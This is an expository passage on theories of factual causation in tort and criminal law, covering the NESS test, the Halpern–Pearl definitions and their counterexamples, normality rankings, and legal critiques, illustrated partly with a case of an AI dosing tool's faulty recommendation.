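In the case of the merging fires, one set of conditions contains the first fire, a standing house, oxygen, dry fuel along the route, wind in the right direction, and no rain or fire crew able to stop the blaze. All of these conditions were present, and together they were sufficient to destroy the house. Without the first fire, the rest of the set would not have been sufficient, because the set does not include the second fire. The first fire was therefore a cause. The same reasoning applies to a matching set with the second fire in place of the first, so the second fire was a cause too.

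Wright and Puppe argue that when we leave a condition such as the other fire out of the set, we must still check that it did not prevent the set from being complete, so we are not pretending it was absent. If the first fire had destroyed the house before the second arrived, any set containing the second fire would be incomplete because the house was no longer standing, and the second fire would not be a cause. The test thus distinguishes merging fires from pre-emption without describing the harm in artificial detail.

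A person whose fire was a cause of the damage is not necessarily liable for it. Wright and Puppe recognize a separate "no worse off" limit on liability, for injuries that would almost certainly have happened anyway because of something nobody was responsible for. A person whose negligent fire merged with a fire started by lightning helped burn down the house, but might escape liability because the owner would have lost it anyway. This limit keeps much of what seems right about the but-for test, but applies it to liability instead of the definition of causation.

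Pollution cases like that of the 26 mills are harder because no single discharge was either necessary or sufficient. In a 1985 example of Wright's, summarized in adambrown.info's *wright causation in tort law*, an injury requires five units of pollution, and seven defendants each discharge one unit. If any one of them had discharged nothing, six units would have remained, so none is a but-for cause, and one unit alone would have done no harm.

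Any defendant's unit together with four of the others makes a sufficient set of five, and removing that defendant's unit leaves four, which is too few. There are 15 ways to choose the other four, but the test requires only one such set, so each of the seven defendants is a cause.

Even the test's supporters disagree about unequal discharges. Halpern discusses another of Wright's examples, in which one defendant discharges 15 units, another discharges 13, and it takes 14 to cause the injury. The 15 units are a but-for cause. The 13 units seem unnecessary to any sufficient set, because a set with both discharges would be sufficient without them. Wright's solution is to describe the larger discharge less precisely, using only the fact that the first defendant discharged *at least* one unit. The 13 units are sufficient together with this fact, which isn't sufficient by itself, so they are a cause.

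Puppe rejects this move and doesn't count the smaller discharge. Halpern thinks the answer depends on what the first defendant could have done. If it could release only 15 units or none, the second defendant's 13 units were not a cause, but if it could adjust the flow, they were. It seems odd that one company's causal role depends on the valves in another company's plant. Wright's approach avoids this, but it makes even a single drop from the second defendant a cause. He relies on a later rule to excuse trivial contributions, as the American Law Institute does for Harriet's push on the car.

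The sizes of the contributions may be unknown. In *Corey v. Havener*, a Massachusetts case from 1902, two motorcycles startled a horse. Probably nobody could have proved that the noise of either one was necessary or sufficient, or even that it completed a sufficient set. The court asked only whether each had contributed. For such cases Wright suggests a looser version of the test, which counts a factor as a cause if it was a coherent part of a completed causal process, even if there was more of that factor than the process required. This is sensible, but it is close to asking whether the factor "contributed", and Wright and Puppe themselves complain that this word merely restates the question.

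### Uptake by courts and the Restatement

The American Law Institute's third restatement uses the NESS test in its commentary but does not state it in its formal rules. Wright and Puppe object to section 27, the rule for multiple sufficient causes, which they see as another modified but-for test. Read literally, section 27 could also count a pre-empted factor, such as a fire that arrives after the house has burned down, as a cause. The commentary excludes pre-emption cases from section 27 but gives courts no criterion for recognizing them.

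A few courts have used the test. In *June v. Union Carbide* (2009), a federal appeals court accepted it but held that the claimants had not satisfied it. In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court heard the case of a man who possessed images of a child's sexual abuse. Many other people had the same images, and the victim suffered from knowing that the images circulated so widely. The Court described alternatives to the but-for test as "a kind of legal fiction", but it still treated each possessor as a cause of the harm. Wright and Puppe think the Court reached this result by NESS reasoning.

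They consider *Burrage*, from the same year, a mistake. Under the NESS test, the question would have been whether the heroin was a necessary part of some combination of the drugs in Banka's body that was sufficient to kill him. That is easier for a prosecutor to prove than but-for causation, and it may be too easy for a charge that carries a 20-year minimum sentence.

When Wright and Puppe surveyed the law in 2016, most courts had never considered the test and continued to use phrases such as "substantial factor". West (2013), in *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, urged the Scottish courts to consider it. Wright (2021), who invented the test, reported in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* that academics generally accept it and that courts increasingly do once someone draws their attention to it.

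### The poisoned tea

Halpern's main objection is that nobody has defined "sufficient". He illustrates it with a pre-emption case adapted from Wright. Claire poisons Pamela's tea, and Pamela drinks it and dies. The poisoning and the drinking are together sufficient for death, but the drinking alone is not, so the test correctly counts the poisoning as a cause.

In a variant like Johnson's example of Bob, Mary and Dave, David shoots Pamela dead before the poison can act, so he killed her and Claire did not. But Claire still poisoned the tea and Pamela still drank it. If those two facts were sufficient for death before, they seem sufficient now, and the test again counts the poisoning as a cause.

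Wright replies that the set is incomplete, because poisoned tea kills only someone who is alive when the poison takes effect, and Pamela was already dead. Halpern answers that adding the condition that she was alive does not make the set any more sufficient. If Claire poisoned the tea and Pamela drank it, then either Pamela was alive when the poison took effect and died of it, or she was already dead. These two facts therefore guarantee her death without the added condition.

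Halpern adds that it is hard to know when to stop adding conditions to the set. Some people might be immune to the poison, and there might be an antidote, so perhaps the set should include the facts that Pamela was not immune and that nobody gave her an antidote.

Wright has since distinguished two kinds of sufficiency. A set is *lawfully* sufficient for death if the laws of nature guarantee death given the set. It is *causally* sufficient only if it fulfils every condition in the "if" part of a causal law whose "then" part is death. The law about death by poisoning requires the victim to be alive when the poison acts. Pamela's case did not fulfil that law, though it did fulfil the law about death by gunshot. Halpern's argument therefore shows that the poisoned tea was lawfully sufficient for her death, but it was not causally sufficient, and Wright requires causal sufficiency for causation.

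This gives the right answer but makes the test less informative. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, warn that the test may be circular if we can apply it only by already understanding the special kind of sufficiency that causes have. Halpern complains that Wright never defines a "causal law" or says when one is "relevant".

Fumerton and Kress also point out that the test assumes a deterministic world, in which a complete set of conditions guarantees its effect. Some processes may not be deterministic, and Puppe thinks that cancer develops partly by chance. For such processes, she would count a condition as a cause if it raised the probability of the harm. Wright disagrees, because this would apparently make anything that increased the risk beforehand a cause of the harm that followed.

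### Sufficiency in a causal model

*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) makes one attempt to define "sufficient" precisely using causal models. A set of facts is "strongly sufficient" for an outcome if it remains sufficient no matter which other actual facts we hold fixed. In the tea case, one of those facts is that Pamela did not die of the poison. If we hold that fixed, the poisoned tea no longer guarantees her death, so it is not a cause.

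Beckers found a case that this version gets wrong. A trainee assassin is supposed to shoot a victim, and a supervisor will shoot if the trainee does not. The trainee loses nerve, and the supervisor kills the victim. The supervisor's shot is a but-for cause of the death, but Halpern's version does not count it as a cause. In this model the victim dies whatever the trainee does, so the empty set is already strongly sufficient and no element is necessary.

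Beckers instead applies the test to one equation at a time, treating each equation as a collection of Wright's causal laws. A set of values is sufficient for an outcome if the outcome's equation yields that outcome whatever values the other variables take. A factor is a *direct* NESS cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of actual values. It is a NESS cause if a chain of direct NESS causes leads from it to the outcome.

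A model of the poisoned tea shows how this works. Assume Pamela drinks the tea. Let C be 1 if Claire poisons it, S be 1 if David shoots, K be 1 if the poison kills Pamela, and D be 1 if she dies. The poison kills her only if David does not shoot first, so K = min(C, 1 − S). She dies if either the poison or the shot kills her, so D = max(K, S). In fact C = 1 and S = 1, which gives K = min(1, 0) = 0 and D = max(0, 1) = 1.

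The shot is a direct NESS cause of the death because S = 1 guarantees D = 1 whatever the value of K, and without S = 1 the set no longer guarantees the death. The poisoning could cause the death only through K, and K = 0, so Claire did not cause the death.

Wright's reply to Halpern therefore works in this model, but only because the model has a variable, K, for whether the poison killed her. Without K, the equation would be D = max(C, S), and the poisoning would count as a cause just as the shot does. To choose the right model, a court needs to know that poison takes time to work and that the shot cut that process short. A pathologist can often tell it this without first deciding who caused the death, so the circularity is less worrying in court than in philosophy. Immunity and antidotes are also less worrying, because a modeller can treat such background conditions as given when writing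 an equation.

The formal version also handles the backup cases where the but-for test fails. If the trainee does shoot, the shot is sufficient for the victim's death and is a cause, even though the supervisor would otherwise have fired. Like the supervisor, the nurse who was about to misread the patient's chart was only a backup. The misreading never happened, so it does not belong to any set of actual conditions, and the tool's bad recommendation was a cause of the injury.

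Supporters of the test disagree about some omissions. In the case of the car without brakes, Beckers's version counts both the defective brakes and the driver's failure to press the pedal as causes of the car's failure to slow down, since each was sufficient for it. Wright and Puppe count only whatever first made it certain that braking would fail, so one of the two might not be a cause.

### When not shooting counts as killing

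The plain NESS test can also find causes where there seem to be none. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, describes two assassins who aim at the same victim. The first is slightly faster. If both shoot, the first bullet kills the victim, who collapses, and the second bullet misses. Suppose the first assassin does not shoot and the second kills the victim.

Under the plain test, the first assassin's failure to shoot is a cause of the death. Because the first assassin did not shoot, the first bullet did not hit. The victim therefore stayed upright, and the second bullet hit and killed the victim. Each step is a direct NESS cause of the next, so every earlier step counts as a cause of the death. Beckers calls this result absurd, because the first assassin's shot would have killed the victim too.

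A lawyer might reply that nobody has a duty to shoot people, so no court would ask whether this omission caused the death. Beckers has a variation that is harder to dismiss. The first assassin wrongly believes that the gun is a flare gun and that firing it would warn the victim to duck. An assassin who then chooses not to fire has bad intentions and, under the plain test, has caused the death, even though firing the gun would not have saved anyone.

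Beckers's solution, the Counterfactual NESS definition, adds a condition about what would have happened otherwise. When a factor causes an outcome through a chain of variables, the definition also requires that some alternative to that factor would not have caused the same outcome through the same chain, or through a shorter chain made up only of variables from it.

| What the first assassin does | Chain to the victim's death | Plain NESS | Counterfactual NESS |
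|---|---|---|---|
| Shoots | Shot → first bullet hits → death | Cause | Cause |
| Does not shoot | No shot → first bullet does not hit → second bullet hits → death | Cause | Not a cause |

In the second row, the alternative is to shoot, which would have led to the death through the variable for the first bullet. That variable is part of the longer chain, so the failure to shoot does not pass. In the first row, the alternative is not to shoot, which would have led to the death only through the variable for the second bullet. That variable is not in the chain from the first assassin's shot, so the shot passes.

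Omissions can still be causes under the added condition. Beckers proves that every but-for cause satisfies the new definition, so the alert's silence in the original overdose case remains a cause. Each of the merging fires also meets the condition, because the absence of a fire would not have burned the house.

Wright is unlikely to welcome the amendment, having told Beckers that he is "fundamentally opposed to counterfactual analyses of causation". It reintroduces the question of what would have happened otherwise, which he and Puppe hoped to keep out of the definition. But the amended test is easier to satisfy than the but-for test, because the same harm may occur in the alternative as long as it occurs by another route. If the tool had recommended the correct dose, the nurse would still have injured the patient by misreading the chart. That is a different route to the injury, so the tool's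 error remains a cause.

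## The Halpern–Pearl definition

The but-for test compares what happened with one alternative, in which the defendant acted differently and everything that depended on that conduct changed with it. The Halpern–Pearl definition also considers alternatives in which some of the actual facts stay as they were. Roughly, A caused B if B would not have happened without A in at least one of these alternatives.

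Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, published the original version in 2001 and an updated version in 2005. Halpern introduced the modified version, which is simpler, in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). All three are still in use. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) sets them out for use with fault trees, which are diagrams engineers use to trace how component failures combine to make a system fail. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) builds on the modified version.

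### Three conditions

The definition applies to a causal model in a particular context. The candidate cause, written X = x, is the fact that one or more variables had the values they did. Under the modified version, X = x is a cause of an outcome B if it meets three conditions:

1. **AC1.** X = x and B both actually happened.
2. **AC2.** There is a set W of other variables, with actual values w, and an alternative value x′ for X, such that B would not have happened if X had been x′ while W stayed at w. In symbols: [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬B.
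3. **AC3.** No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

The arrows in AC2 stand for interventions and ¬ means "not". If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. Otherwise, the modeller must hold the variables in W at their actual values, and these values are the contingency. The modeller can choose any variables for W, and one suitable set is enough for AC2 to hold.

AC3 excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Suppose that dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire. Dropping the cigarette and sneezing, taken together, would also meet AC1 and AC2, because the fire would not have happened if neither had happened. Dropping the cigarette meets those conditions by itself, so AC3 excludes the sneeze.

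In the hospital overdose, the tool's bad recommendation and the silent alert each satisfy the definition with W empty, just as each passed the but-for test. The definition becomes useful when a backup would have caused the harm anyway.

### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

In the rock-throwing example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it otherwise. The model has five variables: ST and BT for whether Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH for whether each one's rock hits the intact bottle, and BS for whether the bottle shatters.

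| Variable | Equation | What happened | Suzy does not throw | Suzy does not throw, BH held at 0 | Billy does not throw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST | ST = u₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| BT | BT = u₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| SH | SH = ST | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| BH | BH = min(BT, 1 − SH) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| BS | BS = max(SH, BH) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If Suzy does not throw and nothing else is held fixed, Billy's rock shatters the bottle anyway, which is why her throw fails the but-for test. But Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle, so AC2 allows us to hold BH at 0. With BH held at 0, the bottle survives if Suzy does not throw. Her throw is therefore a cause.

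The same argument does not work for Billy. The bottle survives only if SH and BH are both 0. SH was in fact 1, and it stays 1 whether we hold it fixed or let it follow Suzy's throw. So the bottle shatters without Billy's throw, whatever we put in W.

The alternative that makes Suzy a cause is odd, because in it Billy throws a well-aimed rock at a standing bottle and somehow misses. Halpern justifies it on the grounds that when people argue that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't, they point out that her rock hit it and his didn't. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, add that holding facts fixed is often useful for studying one causal route. Suppose an applicant's gender affects a loan decision both through salary and through the lender's prejudice about who repays. To find the effect through salary, we would vary gender and hold the lender's view of the applicant's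 reliability fixed.

The definition treats the nurse who was about to misread the patient's chart in the same way as Billy. The nurse did not actually misread it, and if we hold that fact fixed, the patient would have been unharmed without the tool's error, so the error was a cause. As with the poisoned tea, we get this result only if the model has a variable for the backup (here, the misreading).

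### The forest fire and joint causes

The modified version gives a less tidy answer about symmetric overdetermination. In the forest fire where lightning (L) or a match (MD) was enough, the equation is FF = max(L, MD), and both L and MD are 1. If we set L to 0, the match still burns the forest, and holding MD at its actual value of 1 doesn't change that. So the lightning alone fails AC2, and by the same reasoning so does the match. Setting both to 0 prevents the fire. The cause is therefore the lightning and the match together, and each is only *part of* a cause. When the wood is wet and the fire needs both, each is a cause by itself.

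Halpern sees some merit in distinguishing the two cases. A prosecutor might not, since an arsonist could then argue that the match was not a cause. But Halpern also says that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of a cause under the modified version. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) reports that he has since suggested treating "cause" and "part of a cause" as synonyms. Unless a court adopted that reading, it would have the same problem with two merging fires as it has under the but-for test. On that reading, the car's missing brakes and the driver's failure to press the pedal both count as causes of the car's failure to slow down.

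The reading also includes small contributors. When seven companies each discharge one unit of pollution and five units are enough to cause the damage, three companies must stop to prevent it. Any three of the seven are therefore a joint cause, and each company belongs to several such groups. But Harriet, who supplied 1 percent of the force needed to push the car off the mountain, is also part of a cause. If she and four of the others had not pushed, the remaining three would have supplied 99 percent of that force and the car would have stayed put. If only the four others had not pushed, Harriet's 1 percent would have been enough to send the car off the mountain. Robertson's complaint about the NESS test therefore applies equally to this definition.

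Unequal contributions produce more disagreement. In an example of Halpern's, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. The answer depends on how much it takes to kill them:

| Kilograms needed to kill the fish | Modified version | Original and updated versions |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | A and B are each a cause | A and B are each a cause |
| 80 | Only A is a cause | A is a cause; B is too if A could have dumped, say, 50 kilograms |
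| 50 | A and B are a joint cause | A and B are each a cause |

In the middle row, the modified version gives the same result as Puppe, who would not count the smaller discharge as a cause. Halpern concedes that the law would typically count B as well, and thinks a measure of blame might handle the case better than a definition of cause.

Adding detail to a model can turn part of a cause into a cause. Suppose the forest fire model has separate variables for "lightning alone started the fire", "the match alone started it" and "both did". Both did, so the variable for "the match alone" is 0. If we hold it at 0 and take away the lightning, there is no fire, so the lightning is a cause by itself. By the same reasoning, so is the match. But if a modeller adds only the variable for "the match alone", the lightning is a cause and the match is not even part of one. Halpern defends this result by arguing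 that someone who uses such a model is interested only in whether lightning was responsible. An arsonist's lawyer would propose that model, so a court would have to settle who picks the variables.

### Why there are three versions

The original 2001 version allowed more contingencies. A modeller could set other variables to values they never actually had, for example by supposing that nobody dropped the match. The fire then depends on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause in its own right, and so is the match.

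This freedom would also make Billy's throw a cause of the broken bottle, because whether the bottle breaks depends on his throw if we suppose that Suzy does not throw. Halpern and Pearl therefore added a second half to AC2. The outcome must still occur when the candidate cause is present and the contingency holds, even if we reset any of the remaining variables to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this requirement. If Suzy does not throw and we reset BH to its actual value of 0, the bottle stays whole even though Billy throws.

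In 2003 Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a case that the original version got wrong. A prisoner dies if a loader loads a partner's gun and the partner shoots, or if a rival shoots. In fact the loader loads the gun, the partner does not shoot, and the rival kills the prisoner. Loading a gun that nobody fired should not count as a cause of the death. The original version counts it as one because it accepts the contingency in which the partner shoots and the rival does not, where the death depends on the loading.

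The updated version of 2005 closed the gap by requiring that the outcome still occur when we suppose any part of the contingency, as well as the whole. If we suppose only that the rival does not shoot, and leave the partner as he was, the prisoner lives even though the gun is loaded, so loading it is not a cause of his death.

The repair also made it possible for a cause to consist of more than one event. Under the original version, a cause was always a single event, and Halpern and Pearl claimed in 2005 that this was still true of the updated version. Halpern later found a counterexample in which two scanners record the same vote. Under the updated version, the two readings together are a cause of the candidate's victory, but neither is a cause alone.

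More counterexamples followed. In one by the philosopher Brad Weslake, a lamp has three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1, and it lights if at least two switches match. Switch A is at 1, and B and C are both at −1. A matches neither of the others, so it should not count as a cause of the lamp lighting. But the updated version counts it as one, because the lamp would depend on A if B were at 1. In another, by Jonathan Livengood, a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2. The updated version counts only the 17 votes as causes of the victory. If there is also a third candidate, who gets no votes, it counts the two votes for the runner-up as causes too.

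Adding variables to the model resolves many such cases, but Halpern found these solutions unsatisfying. The 2015 version instead requires every variable in a contingency to keep its actual value. Switch B was not at 1, so a contingency cannot set it to 1. This makes the second half of AC2 unnecessary, because the outcome occurs as it did whenever the candidate cause and everything in the contingency have their actual values. The modified version is also easier to compute than the others, although still hard for large models.

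Halpern proved two results about how the versions relate:

- Every single event that is a but-for cause is a cause under all three versions.
- Anything that is part of a cause under the modified version is a cause under the original and updated versions.

The proof of the first result is short, since one can leave the contingency empty. The choice of version therefore does not matter to lawyers in ordinary cases, including the hospital overdose. The second result makes the modified version the strictest, so if a defendant's conduct was not part of a cause under the original version, it was not part of one under the other two.

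### Normality

Some counterexamples come from a deeper problem than the choice of contingency. In one, an assassin carrying poison has a change of heart and leaves the victim's coffee alone. A bodyguard, who doesn't know this, adds an antidote. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Most people would say the antidote did not cause the survival, because there was no poison to counteract.

But the victim survives if the assassin refrains *or* the bodyguard adds the antidote, and both happened. These are the equations of the forest fire under different names. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, point out that any definition based only on the equations has to treat the antidote as it treats the lightning. The antidote is a cause under the updated version and part of a cause, together with the assassin's restraint, under the modified version. The modified version's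 result is little better if "part of a cause" means "cause".

Halpern had proposed a solution in 2008, drawing on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller. They observed that when people imagine how an event might have gone differently, they tend to change what was exceptional rather than what was routine. If a man leaves work at 5:30 as usual, meets unusually heavy traffic and gets home ten minutes late, people blame the traffic rather than his failure to leave at 5:20.

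Halpern therefore ranks possible worlds by how normal they are, and counts a contingency only if the world it describes is at least as normal as the actual one. A world with poison in the coffee and no antidote does not meet this condition, so the antidote does not count as a cause. The condition is "at least as normal" rather than "more normal" because of cases such as an election decided by 6 votes to 5. If every pattern of votes is equally normal, requiring a more normal world would leave the result with no causes.

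The ranking is particularly useful for omissions. Billy is in a hospital with 100 doctors. Doctor 1 is assigned to treat him but forgets, and he stays ill. He would have recovered if any of the other 99 had treated him, so each of their omissions is a but-for cause of his illness, and hence a cause under all three versions. Halpern ranks the possibilities as follows, with higher numbers for stranger worlds:

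| World | Rank |
|---|---|
| No doctor is assigned to Billy and none treats him | 0 |
| One doctor is assigned and treats him | 1 |
| One doctor is assigned and nobody treats him (what happened) | 2 |
| One doctor is assigned and a different doctor treats him | 3 |

We show that Doctor 1's omission was a cause by imagining a world of rank 1, which is more normal than what happened. Doctor 2's omission does not count as a cause because we would have to imagine a world of rank 3, which is less normal than what happened. Adding normality therefore makes the definition stricter than the but-for test. A court can reach the same result without considering normality, because the other doctors had no duty to treat Billy.

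Halpern and Hitchcock replaced the numbers with an ordering in which some worlds are not comparable. They also graded causes by normality, so that a cause is stronger when the alternative that shows it to be a cause is more normal. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) explains that "normal" in their approach covers both what usually happens and what ought to happen.

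That double meaning could cause trouble in court. Suppose the hospital's dosing alert is broken on most days. A world in which it fires is then statistically less normal than the actual world, so the silent alert would not be a cause of the overdose, and the hospital would benefit from its long neglect of the alert. Ranking worlds by what ought to happen avoids this, but it brings a judgment about proper conduct into the question of factual cause, which courts try to keep separate from fault. In *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013), Halpern and Hitchcock accept that their account makes actual causation partly subjective. This does not worry them, because the causal model still represents the objective facts about what depends on what.

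Considering normality does not correct the updated version in every case. An engineer flips a railway switch and sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. If we imagine that the left-hand track was blocked, the arrival depends on the flip, so the updated version counts the flip as a cause. Considering normality rules out this answer, because blocked tracks are abnormal. But now suppose that both tracks were actually blocked and the train did not arrive. If we imagine the left-hand track clear, the failure to arrive depends on the flip, and normality does not rule this out, because a clear track is more normal than a blocked one. The modified version avoids both mistakes because it does not let us change the state of either track.

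The modified version still needs normality in other cases. Suppose the assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has already added the antidote, to make the bodyguard look good. If we hold the poison fixed, the victim's survival depends on the antidote, so the antidote counts as a cause under all three versions. That is hard to accept, because there would have been no poison without the antidote. The result relies on a world in which the assassin adds poison without the antidote being there, which contradicts the assassin's plan. If we rank that world as abnormal, the antidote no longer counts as a cause, which is the answer most people expect.

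### But-for causation, given a fact

Halpern and Pass restate the modified version in terms lawyers may find more familiar. A caused B if both happened and, for some true statement C, B would not have happened had A not happened while C remained true. A must also contain nothing unnecessary. Suzy's throw was a but-for cause of the broken bottle *given that Billy's rock did not hit it*.

This formulation works with any theory of what would have happened otherwise, so it does not require a causal model. For example, it can use the philosophers' approach of considering the possible worlds closest to the actual one. It also covers causes that the usual definition cannot express, such as a person's beliefs or the fact that one of two things happened. For causal models, Halpern and Pass prove that the new definition agrees with the modified version if C only states the actual values of variables.

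Without the proviso, C could be any true statement, and any event would count as a cause of any other. For example, the statement "either Billy threw or the bottle did not shatter" is true because Billy threw. If he had not thrown and the statement had still been true, the bottle would not have shattered, so his throw would count as a cause. A similar statement would make the weather in another country a cause too. A lawyer using this version would have to pick facts like "Billy's rock did not hit", and could not use statements constructed to produce the answer.

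The restatement also permits *backtracking*, in which a change to one event implies that earlier events were different too. If Suzy and Billy do everything together, the most similar world in which Billy does not throw may be one in which Suzy also stays at home. The bottle survives in that world, so Billy's throw counts as a cause. An intervention in a causal model never has this effect, because it leaves everything earlier unchanged. Including the background facts in C excludes backtracking from the new definition.

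Halpern and Pass give an example in which they think the usual definition may go wrong. Bob is in a room with a ticking bomb that he can defuse by entering a secret 100-digit code. He runs away and the bomb explodes. Under the modified version, running away caused the explosion, because he could have prevented it by entering the right code. Under the new definition, if C can only state the values of variables, the answer depends on what Bob would have entered had he stayed. If he didn't know the code, running away was not a cause. They think the usual answer may be better if the code has only one digit.

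Bob's case matters for liability because AC2 allows *any* alternative value x′, whereas tort law compares the defendant's conduct with careful conduct. Suppose the developer had built in a dose limit that was too high to stop the overdose. A lower limit would have stopped it, so under the definition the developer's chosen limit is a cause of the injury, even if every careful developer would have chosen the same one. A court using the definition would need to restrict x′ to what a careful defendant would have done.

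The equations in these models are also deterministic, while many AI systems can give different answers to the same question. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* notes that Beckers extended the definition to nondeterministic models in 2025.

### Beckers's objections

Halpern admits that no one can convincingly prove a definition of causation right, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful. Beckers objects to how the successive versions were developed. Someone finds an example where the definition gives a counterintuitive answer, someone else revises the definition to fix it, and the cycle repeats. Beckers doubts that this can ever produce agreement, because there are too many examples and even more intuitions about them.

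Beckers instead starts from the idea behind the NESS test. Combining six definitions of "sufficient" with two of "necessary" gave twelve possible tests. The modified version proved equivalent to one of them, while the original and updated versions matched none. The link with the NESS test is weaker than it sounds. In the matching test, a set of actual facts is sufficient if the outcome follows from it in the actual context, with everything else running as usual. Wright would hardly recognize this as sufficiency, since every set of actual facts passes, however irrelevant, and only the necessity condition can rule anything out.

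Beckers also gives ordinary counterexamples. In one, which originated with Clark Glymour and colleagues, five people on a ranch vote on whether to go on a round-up. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the other four all vote against the first, the first person's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote to go and the other three vote to stay, so all five go.

Halpern and Beckers agree that the first two votes should be the causes. Under the modified version, the first vote is a but-for cause. The second is not, because if the second voter had switched, the first voter would have been the only one voting to go and would still have won. Switching the second vote reverses the result only if one of the last three voters also switches to going, which leaves an ordinary majority for staying. So the second vote is part of a cause, but so is each of the three votes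 to stay, even though those voters opposed the round-up.

Halpern responds by adding variables that show which of the three rules decided the result. If we hold fixed that the second rule did not apply, switching the second vote is enough to change the result, and the last three votes no longer count among the causes. This seems reasonable, since anyone explaining the result would mention the rule. Beckers would prefer a definition that gives the right answer without the extra variables.

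Another counterexample, by Ivar Rosenberg and Clark Glymour, is more troubling for the law. A gang leader orders an obedient gang to join in a murder, and they all shoot the victim at once. Any one shot would have been enough. The others shoot only because the leader does, so the leader is a but-for cause: without the leader's action, nobody would have shot and the victim would have lived. If one follower had not shot, the victim would still have died, so the follower is not a cause. The follower is not part of a joint cause with the leader either, because AC3 does not allow a cause to have unnecessary parts, and the leader's action is a cause without the follower's. Under the definition, only the leader caused the death, which Rosenberg and Glymour call a "morally intolerable result". They report that Halpern accepts it.

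A defender of the definition could avoid this result by borrowing Halpern's treatment of the forest fire. Suppose there is one follower, and the model has a variable for "the leader's bullet alone killed the victim". Both bullets killed him, so the variable's actual value is 0. If we hold it at 0 and remove the follower's shot, the victim survives, so the follower is a cause. But this resembles the proposal to say that a man died "from two bullet wounds", and adding a similar variable would make Burrage's heroin a cause of Banka's death.

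Beckers's most systematic objection uses variations on the prisoner's death. In each row below, the loader loads the partner's gun, the rival shoots and the prisoner dies. The rows differ only in what the partner does and how that is connected with the rival's shot.

| Does the partner shoot? | Connection with the rival | Is the loading a cause or part of one? (modified version) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | Yes |
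| Yes | Partner shoots because the rival does | No |
| Yes | Rival shoots because the partner does | Yes |
| No | None | No |
| No | Partner holds back because the rival shoots | No |
| No | Rival shoots because the partner holds back | Yes |

The last row is the hardest to defend. As Beckers argues, the partner's gun never went off, so it should not matter why the rival shot. The modified version counts the loading as a cause because the prisoner would have lived if the loader had not loaded the gun *and* the partner had pulled the trigger. The partner's gun would have been empty, and the rival would have seen no need to shoot.

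If parts of causes did not count as causes, the loader would no longer be a cause in the last row, but the lightning and the match would no longer be causes of the forest fire either. Normality offers a more selective defence, since one could rank a world in which the partner fires an unloaded gun as less normal than what happened. That requires a judgment about what is normal for this gang, and it would not explain the second row, where the loaded gun fired but the loading still does not count as a cause. Under the definition Beckers prefers, which is closely related to the Counterfactual NESS definition, the loading was a cause in every case where the partner shot and in no others.

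## The case against deciding legal cause by formula

Researchers have usually answered counterexamples by proposing a better definition. Some legal scholars think no such definition should decide cases, even one that handles all the standard examples correctly. The legal philosopher Michael Moore finds more variety in decided cases than the usual tests allow. Jane Stapleton, a torts scholar, argues that the law has its own purposes in asking about causes and need not borrow its definition from philosophy. The main technical doubt is that the answer depends on who builds the model.

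### What courts do with causes

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on legal causation, Moore treats a court's official test as only one clue to what "cause" means in law, along with the pattern of results in decided cases and the values that causal rules serve. He lists 16 facts about how courts in the English-speaking world assign liability for harm.

Several of them concern harms with more than one source. Moore finds different patterns for acts, for omissions, and for what philosophers call double prevention, where someone stops another person from preventing a harm, for example by holding back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns. The table assumes that everyone at fault for an omission had a legal duty to act.

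| Pattern | Acts | Omissions | Blocking a rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each was needed | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Each was enough alone | Liable, and almost always even if the other source was natural | Usually not liable, and never if the other source was natural | Usually not liable, and never if the other source was natural |
| One pre-empted the other | Only the one that took effect is liable | Cannot happen | Only the one that took effect is liable |

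The middle row is awkward for any definition that looks only at equations. The car without brakes, like the coffee with the antidote, has the same equation as the forest fire, so such a definition has to treat it like a fire. Courts hold both people liable when two careless fires merge, but they usually hold neither liable when two omissions were each enough. (An alert that never fires and a nurse who ignores alerts belong with the omissions.)

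A defender of the Halpern–Pearl definition could reply that these are facts about liability, and that a court may excuse someone who did cause a harm. Wright's "no worse off" limit works this way. But the defender must still explain why such a limit protects people who fail to act more readily than people who light fires.

Another of Moore's facts is that an act does not count as a cause if it did not make the harm more likely, even if the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose the overdosed patient sues the hospital for adopting the dosing tool, even though the tool halves overdoses. If the patient would have been unharmed without the tool, adopting it was a but-for cause, and therefore a cause under every version of the Halpern–Pearl definition. The cases Moore relies on suggest that it was not a cause.

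Coincidences raise a similar difficulty. A railway negligently delays a train, and much later, far down the line, a flood hits the train. The delay was a but-for cause of the damage, but Moore finds it unwelcome to call the delay a cause. Ranking worlds by normality doesn't help, since a punctual train is more normal than a delayed one. Most lawyers would leave this case to proximate cause, which is reasonable as long as nobody expects the formula to decide proximate cause too.

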